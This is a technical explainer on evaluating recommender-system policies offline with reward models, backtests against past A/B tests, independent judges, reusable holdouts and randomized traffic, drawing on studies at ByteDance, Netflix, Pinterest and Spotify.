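The offline difference of 5 points may be noise, because the second policy's offline gain varied between evaluation days with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The live difference is also uncertain, because ByteDance compared each policy with the old system but didn't compare the two directly. The published results allow a rough check. A gain of 1.41% that is significant at the 5% level must be at least 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error is at most 0.72 points. If the groups were equal in size, the difference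 between the two policies would have about the same standard error. That difference is 1.22 points, which is at least 1.7 standard errors, so it may or may not be significant.

ByteDance took the offline scores from "the reward model" and describes no separate judge. If each policy's offline gain was measured with the model or models that had trained it, the policy trained against one model would have had an advantage offline, because one model is usually easier to exploit than an average of three. A lower score for the policy trained against the ensemble could then mean that the ensemble was harder to exploit, that the policy was worse, or both.

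The company also notes that the ensemble differs from the single model in its averaging, data and penalty, so the test cannot isolate the effect of any of them. It adds that the score for a slate and the sales value per user are different quantities, so the gap between 28.70% and 2.63% does not measure how much the reward models overestimated. It also says the ensemble does not remove errors that all three models share.

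It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to the live gain. Before this training, the policy scored 4% below the old system on sales, so the training accounts for all of the offline gain in sales. But the live test compared complete systems, and ByteDance reports no live result for the policy without reinforcement learning.

### Netflix's choice of what to launch

Netflix has so far launched the version of its homepage policy that does not depend on a reward model. In *GenPage*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a single model that builds the entire Netflix homepage, row by row. They first trained it to imitate pages that users had responded well to, then tried two ways to improve it.

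One method uses an internal formula, tuned through past A/B tests, to turn each logged response into a numerical reward. Watching a whole series in a night, for example, earns a higher reward than watching ten minutes of a film. The model learns to predict whether each title's reward will be positive or negative, and larger rewards carry more weight in training. In a live test, this version raised Netflix's main engagement measure by 0.24%, one of the company's largest gains from an algorithm in recent years.

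This version has some caution built in, because the team adds randomly chosen titles as negative examples during training. Suppose this adds 100 failures to every title's record. A title with 3 successes in 12 showings falls from a 25% success rate to 2.7%, while one with 300 in 1,200 falls only to 23%. The adjustment keeps lucky niche titles off the page, but it also favours popular ones.

The other way is to train a reward model to predict the value of a whole page, including pages no user has seen, and then use reinforcement learning to produce pages with higher predicted value. Wang and colleagues at Netflix expect more from this in the long run because it can account for how rows affect one another. They also expect the reward model to be reliable mainly on pages like those the production system makes, so they use a KL penalty. They had not launched this version, so the 0.24% gain is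 not evidence for it.

### How independent were the judges?

These studies used several kinds of judge. The table leaves out Netflix's homepage, where the version trained against a reward model was not tested live.

| Study | Reward used in training | What judged the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Jeunen and Goethals | Click model | Simulated users |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Rating model | The same model, and past ratings |
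| Xu and colleagues | Click predictions from the shop's ranking model | The same ranking model, past choices and live users |
| *OneTrans-GSR* | One or three slate models, plus a repurchase model | The reward model's scores, and live users |

The simulated and live users were independent of the training reward and give the strongest evidence in each study that has them. Past ratings and choices are independent in the narrower sense that no reward model produced them, so a policy cannot raise its hit rate by exploiting a reward model. But they favour policies that stay close to old behaviour, including the imitation methods that two of the teams recommend.

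None of the three company studies in the table describes judging policies offline with reward models that were kept out of training. JD.com's study comes nearest, because its ranking model predicts both clicks and orders, and the team trained the policy only on the click predictions. The order predictions are not an independent check, though. Both kinds of prediction come from one network trained on one log, so a policy that exploits errors in the click predictions can easily raise the order predictions too. When the team trained on the reward alone, the predicted order score for the top ten rose by 5%, but the hit rate fell. With the fixed mixture, the score also rose by 5%, but live engagement did not measurably change.

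## How often do offline verdicts match live experiments?

ByteDance's two policies ranked in opposite orders offline and live, but a single reversal does not show how often a judge gets the order wrong. A company can estimate how often this happens with a *backtest*, in which it scores policies from its own past A/B tests and compares the scores with the live results.

### Running a backtest

1. Collect past A/B tests, including those the candidate lost, with a working copy of both policies and the live result.
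2. For each test, train the judge only on events logged before the test began.
3. Run both policies on stored requests from before the test, score them, and subtract to get the candidate's predicted gain.
4. Compare the predicted gain with the live one.

The cut-off date in step 2 matters because once a test starts, the log contains users' responses to the candidate. A judge trained on those responses would do well in the backtest, but the company will have no such responses for its next candidate. The same information can also leak through the judge's inputs. For example, a product representation pretrained last month already reflects the clicks in last year's tests.

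The team trains a new judge for every past test, so the backtest evaluates the method of building judges, including the inputs, the design and the rule for combining an ensemble's members. The company needs to know how well this method works because it will also train a new judge for its next candidate.

### Four measures of agreement

*Sign agreement* is the share of tests in which the judge correctly predicted whether the candidate would win. *Rank correlation* measures whether larger predicted gains go with larger live gains. Kendall's τ is the share of candidate pairs that the judge orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, and Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Both range from −1 to 1. The *error in the size of the effect* is the average absolute difference between the predicted and live gains. *Regret* is what the company loses by following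 the judge instead of the live results.

A judge can do well on one measure and badly on another. Here are invented results for two judges.

| Past test | Live gain | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0% | +8.0% | +0.5% |
| 2 | +1.0% | +6.0% | +1.5% |
| 3 | −0.5% | +3.0% | −1.5% |
| 4 | −1.5% | +1.0% | −0.5% |
| **Correct signs** | | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **Kendall's τ** | | 1.00 | 0.33 |
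| **Average error** | | 4.25 points | 1.00 point |

If the company launched every candidate with a positive predicted gain, it would launch all four using judge X and lose an average of 0.5 points per test, but lose nothing using judge Y. If the four were competing for one test slot, the company would pick the best candidate using judge X. Using judge Y, it would pick the second best, which gives a regret of 1 point. The company should therefore compute regret for the decision it actually makes with the scores.

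### Why a few tests prove little

A judge that gets 9 signs out of 10 right sounds reliable. The usual exact 95% interval for its true accuracy $p$ runs from the value at which 9 or more correct signs would occur only 2.5% of the time to the value at which 9 or fewer would:

$$10p^9(1-p) + p^{10} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.555 \qquad\qquad 1 - p^{10} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.997$$

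The judge's accuracy could be barely better than chance or close to perfect. If it predicted the correct sign in 90 of 100 experiments, the confidence interval for its accuracy would narrow to between 82% and 95%.

Ten tests are even weaker evidence if the team used them to choose the judge. If it tries 20 designs whose predictions are independent coin flips, the chance that at least one gets 8 or more of the 10 signs right is about two in three. The team should keep some tests aside until it has settled on a design. It should also check how well a constant guess would do, because if 8 of the 10 candidates lost, predicting a loss every time gets 8 signs right.

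The live results are uncertain too. If a candidate's true gain equals one standard error of the live measurement, the test will show a loss 16% of the time, so a judge that always predicted the true sign would agree with only 84% of such tests. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) argues that an A/B test can pick the wrong policy more often than an offline evaluation does. An A/B test compares different groups of users, while offline methods score both policies on the same data, so part of the error cancels, as it does when every member of an ensemble scores both policies. The argument is sound for sampling error, but shared data can't cancel a judge's bias towards one of the two policies. Counting only statistically significant tests would remove most of the disagreements caused by noise in the live test, but it would also leave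 mainly large effects, whose signs are easier to predict.

### Past tests are a filtered sample

Companies mostly test candidates that already looked good offline. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are truly better than the live policy, and the judge gets the sign right for 80% of both the good and the bad candidates. It gives a positive score to 16 of the 20 good candidates and 16 of the 80 bad ones. The company tests those 32, and half of them win.

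The judge assessed 80 of the 100 candidates correctly, and using it raised the share of winners among tested candidates from 20% to 50%. A backtest on these tests would nevertheless find a sign agreement of 50%, which looks like guessing. Every candidate in the archive had a positive score, so sign agreement there is just the share of tests that succeeded. A backtest can't count the four good candidates with negative scores because they were never tested.

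Filtering also weakens correlations. If scores and true gains are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, and the company tests only the top-scoring tenth, the correlation among the tested candidates is about 0.29.

The bias can also make the judge look more accurate than it is. Cautious engineers may have tested only small changes to the live policy, where a judge's predictions are usually most accurate. The cleanest remedy is to test a few randomly chosen candidates, including some with poor scores, on a small share of traffic.

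Tests that remove something also help, because they aren't limited to candidates that looked good. In *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), Netflix removed groups of rows from its recommender and measured how much engagement it lost. It compared these losses with an offline estimate of each row's contribution, which reweights logged outcomes by propensities and uses no reward model. Across 11 tests, the estimate accounted for 82% of the variation in the live results, but with so few tests, a 95% interval would run from roughly 45% to 95%. The team also tried several estimators before choosing one, so the 82% figure is too favourable if these tests guided the choice.

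### A backtest on bonuses for watching advertisements

*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a backtest of a reward-model judge at ByteDance. The policies set the bonus a user is offered for watching an advertisement. This is simpler than choosing a page of recommendations, but the judge still has to evaluate actions that don't appear in the logs.

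For a stored request and a bonus $a$, the judge predicts the probability $p$ that the user accepts, the probability $q$ that a user who accepts watches to the end, and the average revenue $m$ from an accepted offer. The company pays the bonus only if the user finishes, so the predicted profit is

$$p\,m - p\,q\,a$$

For example, a 5-cent bonus with $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.8$ and $m = 8$ cents earns 2 cents. If an 8-cent bonus raised $p$ to 0.6 and $q$ to 0.9, the profit would fall to about half a cent. The judge adds up these predictions for each user and averages the totals over users held out from training. It is separate from the learned simulator of user behaviour that the team used to train some of the policies.

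ByteDance had run four live tests between March and June, each with more than 10 million devices per group. The policies came from a causal model that chose each bonus separately and from two offline reinforcement learning methods, TD3+BC and IQL. The team scored the original policies on logs from shortly before each launch. The table gives the candidate's change in net profit per user.

| Test | Live policy | Candidate | Live result | Judge's prediction |
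|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Causal model | TD3+BC | +7.7% | +9.0% |
| B | TD3+BC | IQL | −0.9% | −2.4% |
| C | TD3+BC | IQL with simulator | +8.0% | +8.2% |
| D | IQL with simulator | IQL | −6.6% | −8.6% |

The offline and live results have the same sign in all four tests, so a company that launched only what the judge scored above zero would have made the right choice each time, based on the measured results. However, the live result of test B was far from significant, so only three of the matches are informative. Three correct signs out of three are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 29% to 100%. Kendall's τ is 0.67 because the judge ranked tests A and C in the wrong order, though their live results were nearly equal. The average error was 1.25 percentage points, and the judge overstated the size of the change in every test.

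The tests are also not independent, because test D deliberately reversed test C's improvement. Multiplying their live results (1.080 × 0.934 = 1.009) puts plain IQL within 1% of TD3+BC, as test B had already suggested. Reversals are still worth running because they add a policy the company expects to lose, and archives usually contain few of those. Another weakness is that, in test A, the team scored a copy of the causal model, trained to imitate the original's recorded decisions, because ByteDance had lost the original's files.

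The size of the predicted changes also depended on which logs the team used. When it scored the same policies again on one older dataset, so that all of them faced identical users and requests, the predicted changes for the four tests were 3.9%, 0.7%, 6.0% and −5.4%. The large differences kept their signs, but the average error rose to about 2.1 percentage points, and the predicted gain in test A was half the live one. These errors hardly matter for choosing between policies, but they would matter to a company that planned its budget around the predicted profit.

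The team also tried *fitted-Q evaluation*, which estimates the total reward a policy would collect over a sequence of decisions, including the effect of each decision on later ones. It predicted +9.5%, −1.3% and +3.6% for tests A, B and C, an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 1.0 for the judge on the same tests. Three tests can't establish which method is more accurate, but fitted-Q evaluation clearly takes more computing time because it needs a new model for every policy. Checking the saved versions of a policy during a 20-hour training run added 10 hours with fitted-Q evaluation and one hour with the judge, plus about an hour to train the judge once.

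Zhao and colleagues claim only that the judge can rank policies before launch, not that it gives unbiased estimates of profit. The judge scores a fixed set of requests, so it does not measure how a policy changes the number of offers users later receive. In test D, for example, plain IQL raised offers per user by 22%. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the judge and the training simulator share most of their inputs and targets. If both make the same errors, the judge will overrate policies that learned from the simulator.

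### No backtest of what an ensemble adds

No backtest found so far isolates the benefit of judging with several reward models instead of one. ByteDance trained its bonus judge with three random seeds for other comparisons, but each copy scored only the policies from its own seed. Meta's production test compared individual reward models and corrections to them. The live test in *OneTrans-GSR* used an ensemble to train a policy rather than to judge one.

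*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* compares a group of judges with a single one, though the judges are six queries to one language model. Each query describes a user's history and two slates and asks which slate the user would prefer. Half of the queries show the slates in reverse order, because language models often favour an option for its position, and the majority vote decides. Accuracy here means agreement with a score computed from logged behaviour and from properties such as variety, and no live experiment checked the votes. By this measure, every model did better with six votes than with one, and larger majorities were more often right.

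The missing comparison would score the same past tests with each reward model and with their average, then compare the errors. The difficulty is getting enough tests. Suppose a single model gets the sign right in 80% of tests and the ensemble in 85%, with only the ensemble right in 10% of tests and only the single model right in 5%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 470 tests. Errors in the predicted size carry more information than signs, so a company with a few dozen tests should compare size errors instead.

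### Simulated users and relevance judges

Other offline judges use language models instead of reward models trained on clicks. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who browse a site page by page. *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?* (Penha, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate how much a user would want a given item. The next table compares their published evidence with ByteDance's.

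| Study | What the judge was compared with | Signs | Rank correlation | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 4 live tests | 4 of 4 | 0.67 (Kendall) | 1.25 points |
| Bougie and colleagues | 55 live tests | Not reported | Highest of the simulators compared | Not reported |
| Penha and colleagues | Ratings by 51 people | Not applicable | 0.87 (Kendall) | Not applicable |

AlignUSER's language model first learns to predict which page follows each action. It then compares a real user's action with plausible alternatives and learns to explain why the user's choice was better. In recorded shopping sessions, it predicted a person's exact next action 51% of the time, compared with 24% for the best earlier simulator.

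The 55 live tests came from a food recommendation platform and measured the average number of pages visited. The team used the simulator to estimate this average for each strategy in a test. The version with extra memory and reasoning steps had the highest Spearman correlation with the live outcomes, significantly above the other simulators. The written results include this ranking but not the correlation itself.

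Fifty-five tests is a large archive for published work, but even with that many, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.68. A bigger problem is that the correlation may compare page counts across tests rather than gains within them. A simulator could then score well by predicting higher counts for tests on busier parts of the site, without predicting which strategy won. More page visits are also an ambiguous sign of success on a food platform, because they can mean that people couldn't find anything they wanted.

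Penha and colleagues at Spotify used a public collection in which 51 people had each rated at least 600 films they hadn't rated before, on a scale starting at "not interested". They gave GPT-5 up to 1,000 films from each person's history and had it predict the same ratings. They then ranked 14 recommender systems, once by the people's ratings and once by the predicted ones. With 100 predictions per person, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.87, so about 93% of pairs of systems came out in the same order. When they instead ranked the systems by how well they predicted users' later choices in an ordinary log, τ with the ranking from people's ratings was only 0.33.

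The model was much less accurate about single films. Given one film a person wanted to see and one they didn't, it scored them in the right order 56% of the time, tied them 26% and reversed them 18%. As with reward models, errors about individual items partly cancel in a system's average.

These results measure agreement with what the 51 people said they would like to watch, not with live outcomes, and people often express interest in films they never watch. If rankings based on such ratings matched live results for 65% of pairs of systems, a judge that agreed with the ratings on 93% of pairs could match live results on anywhere from 58% to 72%. The company could therefore learn little from the judge's high τ about how well it predicts live behaviour.

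Spotify also used a relevance judge to choose between two podcast recommenders. The model trained to rely less on popularity scored 0.890 with the judge, against 0.734 for the other, and twenty employees also preferred its recommendations. On past listening, however, it scored only 0.295 against 0.512, plausibly because it showed people something new. Penha and colleagues give no live result for the pair, and they say that relating offline measures to A/B results needs further work.

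### Experiments designed to test a metric

Even without a large archive of past experiments, a company can run one live experiment to find out which offline metrics correlate with which live outcomes, as Wilm and Normann did at OTTO. They tested five versions of one model by changing a setting for how much it favours clicks over orders, so they did not have to run five separate models.

Alongside Recall@20, one study used a metric for orders called *order density*, the share of clicked test items in the model's top twenty that users went on to order. A 1% rise in order density went with a 1.3% rise in the share of clicks that led to an order (95% interval 0.3% to 2.2%). The product of the two metrics predicted units sold, and trading some order density for more recall increased units sold.

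The same design would work for a reward-model judge. A team could choose five policies with widely spread scores and check whether the live results track those scores. This would include some low-scoring policies, which ordinary tests filter out.

As with OTTO's five versions, the result might not hold for policies of another design, however many impressions the experiment collected.

### From small changes to large ones

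A backtest built from small changes can miss an error that makes a judge's verdict wrong on a large one. Suppose the live click rate is 5%, and the judge predicts 6% for unfamiliar recommendations whose true rate is also 5%. If a candidate changes 2% of recommendations, its score is 0.02 percentage points too high. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, a live test would need about 19 million impressions per group to detect a difference that small, so the judge would pass the backtest. If a candidate changes 60% of recommendations, the same error adds 0.6 points, an apparent relative gain of 12%.

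Zhao and colleagues measured this kind of failure. Their logs contained bonuses that varied at random by up to 50% above or below the usual amount. They trained one judge only on bonuses within 20% of the usual amount, then tested it on the rest. The total error in its revenue predictions was 30% of actual revenue inside that range and 99% outside it. Predicting zero revenue every time would give an error of 100%.

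They then used this judge and one trained on the full range to score three policies. The two judges gave nearly the same scores to two policies whose average bonuses stayed within the 20% range. The third policy paid much smaller bonuses, often outside that range. For this policy, the narrowly trained judge overestimated revenue and overestimated cost by even more, so it underestimated profit. A judge can therefore undervalue a large change as well as overvalue one.

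The team concludes that the judge's rankings are reliable only near the logged bonuses and that training should keep policies close to them. Recommender developers can apply the same limit by recording each past candidate's overlap with the log and reporting the judge's errors separately for high and low overlap. If a new candidate has less overlap than any in the archive, the backtest provides little evidence about it, and Malmir and colleagues would send it to a live test.

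## How can the judge be kept independent of the policies it scores?

A judge with a good record in backtests can still overrate a new policy if the reward model used to train that policy makes the same mistakes. The size of the problem depends on how strongly the two models' errors correlate. In the earlier shop where every user would click any of 100 items 5% of the time, a policy that shows each user the item with the highest predicted click rate scores 6.25% with the model that made the predictions. Suppose that model is the training reward, the judge's errors are the same size, both sets are normally distributed, and the two models' errors on the same user and item have correlation $\rho$. Then, on the chosen items,

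$$\text{judge's average error} = \rho \times \text{training reward's average error}$$

A judge with unrelated errors would correctly score the policy at 5.0%. The score would rise to 5.6% at an error correlation of 0.5 and to 6.1% at 0.9.

### Separating the judge from the training reward

Training the two models on different users keeps them from sharing most of the errors caused by lucky clicks. In the earlier example of 10,000 rare items, about 200 look popular because of a few lucky clicks. In a second log of the same size from other users, only about four of those 200 would be lucky again, so a judge trained on that log would overrate very few of them. However, a team that splits one log in half gives each model half as many clicks to learn from.

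Training the judge on data from a different period than the policy's reward model protects against temporary patterns, such as a rise in umbrella clicks during two rainy weeks. Using a different architecture protects against errors that come from a model's assumptions. If a policy trained with an item-level reward model learned to fill pages with identical coats, a slate-level judge might detect the problem, while another item-level judge would miss it.

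Removing inputs that the judge shares with the policies can make it less accurate. ByteDance's slate model in *OneTrans-GSR* became much worse at predicting orders without the score from the earlier ranking stage. A company could keep such a score in the training reward and leave it out of the judge. The judge would then be less accurate but also less likely to repeat the ranking stage's errors. This is often worthwhile, because averaging over many users mostly cancels unrelated errors but not shared ones. The same reasoning applies to pretrained representations of users and items.

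Most of the evidence for keeping the judge separate comes from language models, where Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation when they used a more independent evaluator. In recommendation, ByteDance's bonus judge was only partly separate from the simulator used to train some of its policies.

The team should also freeze the judge before training any policy. Otherwise, when a promising policy scores badly, someone may retrain the judge and keep the new version because it gives a better score. Freezing alone does not make the judge independent of the policy. The reward models in *OneTrans-GSR* stay frozen while the policy trains, but the policy is trained against them.

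### Gaps that both models inherit

Training the judge and the reward model on separate data does little to correct errors caused by responses missing from the log. Suppose a shop's live policy showed a niche item only to fans. The shop splits its users at random, then trains the reward model on one half and the judge on the other. If both models give each item a single click rate, both will score a policy of showing the item to everyone at about 0.20, although its true value is 0.056.

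Data from a later month under the same live policy would have the same gap. A judge with a different architecture might predict something other than 20% for the users who never saw the item, but its prediction would come from its assumptions.

### Limiting what engineers learn from the judge

A judge also becomes less independent the more a team uses it. Each score reveals a little about the judge's errors, and engineers keep the changes that scored well. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes this problem for machine-learning benchmarks. Once people adjust their models in response to results on held-out data, the models depend on that data and ordinary confidence intervals no longer apply. Deciding when to stop training is one such adjustment, so a judge quickly loses its independence when a team uses it to score a saved version of its policy every hour.

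The simplest safeguard is to count queries (requests for a score), but how much each answer reveals also matters. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a bound that makes this precise. Suppose that any policy fixed in advance has at most a probability $\beta$ of getting a misleading average on the held-out data. If engineers instead choose the policy after seeing one of $N$ possible sequences of answers, the probability is at most $N\beta$.

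Combined with a standard bound on sampling error, this rule gives the number of held-out requests needed. The table assumes that engineers have received 100 answers and that, with 95% confidence, the next policy's average prediction must be within one percentage point of its average over all such requests.

| What the evaluator reports | Possible records | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 18,000 |
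| Pass or fail, stopping after 3 passes | 167,000 | 79,000 |
| Pass or fail, with no limit | $2^{100}$ | 365,000 |
| Score to the nearest 0.1 points | $1{,}001^{100}$ | 3.5 million |

These figures are for the worst case, in which engineers exploit every answer as fully as possible, and real teams probably do less damage. They are also calculated as if requests were independent, although the same people make repeated requests. Even so, reporting pass or fail instead of a precise score cuts the requirement to about a tenth.

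Organisers of machine-learning competitions often limit the precision of scores and the number of submissions without knowing how well this works. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method designed for these competitions. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the best published score by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the method relies on the idea that a researcher only needs to know whether a model beats the previous best. With a margin of 0.2 points, policies scoring 5.0, 5.1, 5.3, 5.2 and 5.6 would be published as 5.0, 5.0, 5.3, 5.3 and 5.6.

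The theory bounds the error in the published best score. For $n$ held-out examples, the original method's error shrinks roughly as $1/n^{1/3}$, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* improves this to $1/n^{0.4}$ with a randomized version. Ignoring constants, a million examples give errors of about 0.010 and 0.004. The problem for a recommender team is that a margin wide enough to hide noise also hides most real improvements. On a click rate of 5%, a margin of 0.2 percentage points is a relative gain of 4%, and many successful launches gain less than 1%.

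When the allowed queries run out, the team needs a new judge, trained on new data and tested on new requests. Scores from the old and new judges aren't comparable, so the team also has to rescore the live policy with the new judge.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also found a way to answer many more queries from one held-out dataset. They first simulated the danger of reusing held-out data. An analyst had 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random features and an effectively random label, so no rule could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst trained on half of the examples and held out the rest. He kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was reasonably large in both halves, then combined the 500 that did best on the training half. The resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both halves. The held-out half did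 not reveal the overfitting because he had already used it to choose the features. Cross-validation would have failed for the same reason.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For each query:

1. The program computes the average in question on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data.
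3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out average with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. In the simulation, which used a threshold of 0.04, the program prevented the overfitting and reported an accuracy within about 0.04 of the true value. In a second simulation with 20 weakly informative features, the analyst still found a good classifier.

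The proof requires far more data than the simulation. It requires about 1.4 billion held-out examples to answer 100 queries within one percentage point with 95% confidence, while allowing ten of them to use up the budget. If the 100 queries were fixed in advance, about 41,000 examples would be enough. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, so a team would have to use simulations to choose its own.

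For an offline judge, Thresholdout guarantees only that the judge's mean prediction for a policy is close to what the judge would predict on average over all similar requests. It does not check whether the predictions are right. In the niche-item example, the judge predicts 0.20 for every request in both datasets, so Thresholdout returns 0.20 and uses none of its budget. The guarantee addresses sampling error, but the shop's problem is missing overlap. The guarantee also assumes that all requests are independent draws from one unchanging population, which a shop's requests are not.

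### Checking against randomized traffic

Real responses to random recommendations can show whether the judge's predictions are right, and sometimes very few are enough. Suppose the shop shows the niche item to 50 randomly chosen users who are not fans. The judge predicts 10 clicks, but the shop gets 2. If the true click rate were 20%, the shop would get two or fewer clicks only about one time in 800. The shop gets about three fewer clicks from this experiment than it would have by showing those users the popular item. The team must keep these responses out of the judge's training data, or the judge could fit them and pass the check without predicting other users' clicks correctly.

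*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version at Pinterest, where users save images and links called Pins. The home feed ranks Pins by a weighted sum of predicted responses. The team trained a policy to choose two of the weights for each request, one for saves and one for impressions of related Pins. Each weight could take seven values, giving 49 settings. For 1.25% of requests, the system picked a setting at random and recorded what the user did.

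The team trained on 14 days of this random traffic and tested on another 7. To evaluate a policy, they ran it on every test request, kept the requests where its choice matched the random one, and averaged the rewards:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[\pi(x_i) = a_i]\, r_i}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[\pi(x_i) = a_i]}$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is self-normalised IPS with equal propensities, which cancel. The formula contains no reward model, so a policy cannot raise its estimate by exploiting one's errors.

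The difficulty is that most of the random traffic goes unused. With $K$ equally likely actions, only about one request in $K$ matches, so the standard error for a click rate $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The next table takes ten million random requests and a click rate of 5%.

| Random choice among | Matching requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 49 weight settings | 204,000 | 0.05 points |
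| 80 items | 125,000 | 0.06 points |
| 10,000 items | 1,000 | 0.69 points |
| 492,960 three-slot pages from 80 items | 20 | 4.8 points |

Pinterest's method works because it has only 49 actions. Each action is a setting that reorders candidates the usual ranking model has already scored, so users are likely to see a reasonable feed even when the setting is chosen at random. But the method can evaluate only policies that choose among those settings, and a new ranking model would need its own random traffic.

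Even with 49 actions, each policy matches only about 0.026% of Pinterest's requests. The live tests gave each policy 1% of traffic for two weeks, or roughly 78 times as many requests as the offline test. However, the team can reuse the random log for any number of policies, subject to the limits above.

Zhou and colleagues evaluated 25 versions of their policy, which differed in how they balanced the two goals, and ran three of them live. The table gives changes relative to the production system.

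| Version | Saves, offline | Saves, live | Related Pins, offline | Related Pins, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours saves | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| Balanced | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| Favours related Pins | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

The team reports correlations between offline and live results of 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for related Pins. High correlations are easy to get when comparing three versions of one policy that vary along a single trade-off. The offline results ranked the versions correctly on both measures, but the last version's gain in related Pins was about four times as large offline as it was live.

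A second test chose the balance separately for three groups of users, and the offline estimates for the least active group were badly wrong. For the balanced version, they predicted a 3.12% rise in saves, but saves fell by 1.42%. For the version favouring related Pins, they predicted a 0.70% rise, but saves fell by 2.44%. The correlation for this group was still 0.929, because correlation isn't affected by an error that shifts every estimate in the same direction.

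For the most active users, all three live groups received the same policy, so the differences between the groups show how noisy the live results were, with changes in saves ranging from −0.11% to +0.36%. The offline test had predicted a 0.75% rise in related-Pin impressions for these users, but impressions fell in all three groups. The team had picked the only version that seemed to avoid harm on both measures, so the optimiser's curse may explain some of the error. Random traffic protects an evaluation from a reward model's mistakes, but choosing the best of 25 results still depends partly on luck.

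### When the evaluator should decline

The log contains too little evidence to judge some candidate policies, and the evaluator should decline to score them. CASP, Chapagain's penalty on poorly supported policies, can help identify them. Chapagain recommends trying a range of values for $\lambda$, the weight on the support burden, and choosing the smallest that removes policies with unacceptable support. A company can instead set a maximum burden and choose the policy with the highest estimate among those below it.

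In the test on MovieLens, four candidate generators proposed films and a second stage picked one. The dataset doesn't record what users were shown, so Chapagain invented a logging policy. The table compares CASP's choice with the policy that had the highest doubly robust estimate, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| | CASP, λ = 0.05 | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 0.831 | 0.888 |
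| Support burden | 39.6 | 658 million |
| Effective sample size | 213 | 352 |
| Largest weight in the log | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| Choices outside the log's support | Almost none | About 65% |

About two thirds of the choices made by the policy with the highest estimate were ones the logging policy never made. The usual warning signs, effective sample size and largest weight, did not show this because they use only logged events. The policy's effective sample size was higher than that of the policy CASP chose, and its largest weight was almost the same. The burden, by contrast, covers every choice the policy would make. Its value is enormous because zero propensities are replaced with one in a billion, so it indicates missing support, but its size has no meaning.

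The test can't show that CASP chose the better policy, since nobody knows either policy's true value. At $\lambda = 0.05$, a burden of 39.6 subtracts 1.98 from a value that cannot exceed 1, so the penalty largely decided the choice. In the simulations, where true values were known, CASP's choices were worth slightly less on average (0.715) than the policies with the highest estimates (0.718).

CASP always chooses a candidate from the list, so a company that wants it to be able to decline has to add that option. CASP could then decline whenever no candidate meets the limit on burden, or when some ensemble members predict a gain and others a loss. Malmir and colleagues' rule for Meta similarly sends candidates with too many unfamiliar impressions to a live test.

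That test can start small, because large failures are easy to detect. The niche-item policy would cut the shop's click rate from 0.105 to 0.056, and by the usual rule of thumb, about 630 requests per group would be enough to detect the drop. Detecting a 2% relative loss would take about 340,000 per group. A small test protects the company from the errors that missing overlap is most likely to hide, but it can't show whether a modest gain is real. The drawback of declining to score unfamiliar candidates is that they then compete for scarce test slots, and a strict rule could fill every slot with them.

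### Warning signs during training

Training can go wrong long before a policy reaches the judge. The clearest sign is that predicted reward rises while real rewards on held-out random traffic fall. With 204,000 matching requests for each saved version, a drop in click rate from 5.0% to 4.8% is about three standard errors. A falling hit rate on users' past choices is easier to detect but harder to interpret.

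Growing distance from the logging policy is a weaker sign, because a better policy also has to differ from the old one. A team can track the share of a policy's recommendations that rarely or never appear in the log. In the MovieLens test, the policy with the highest estimate took about 92% of its recommendations from one generator, while the policy CASP chose took at most 56% from any one generator.

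If a policy concentrates on rarely shown items, that suggests it is favoring items whose logged click rates were high by luck. If items with fewer than 100 logged impressions go from 2% of recommendations to 30% during training, the team can check those items' click rates in the reserved users' log. If the rates there are ordinary, luck probably explains much of the policy's predicted gain.

The mix of items on a page can also reveal a policy's faults. ByteDance checked its pages for variety, similarity between items, novelty, and repetition of categories the user had not clicked. Without the rules that adjust choices as the policy builds each page, repetition was 3.4% higher than on the old system's pages and novelty was 2.5% lower. With the rules, repetition was 7.7% lower and novelty 1.5% lower. A check on similar items would catch a policy that fills pages with identical coats. But ByteDance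 also rewarded the policy for variety and for avoiding repetition, so good results on those checks are less reassuring than good results on measures the policy was not trained to improve.

### The procedure in order

1. Reserve a random group of users, and split the randomized traffic into one part for monitoring training and another for the final check.
2. Train the judge on some of the reserved users, keeping the rest for scoring. Give it a different design from the training reward and no shared pretrained parts. Backtest it, then freeze it.
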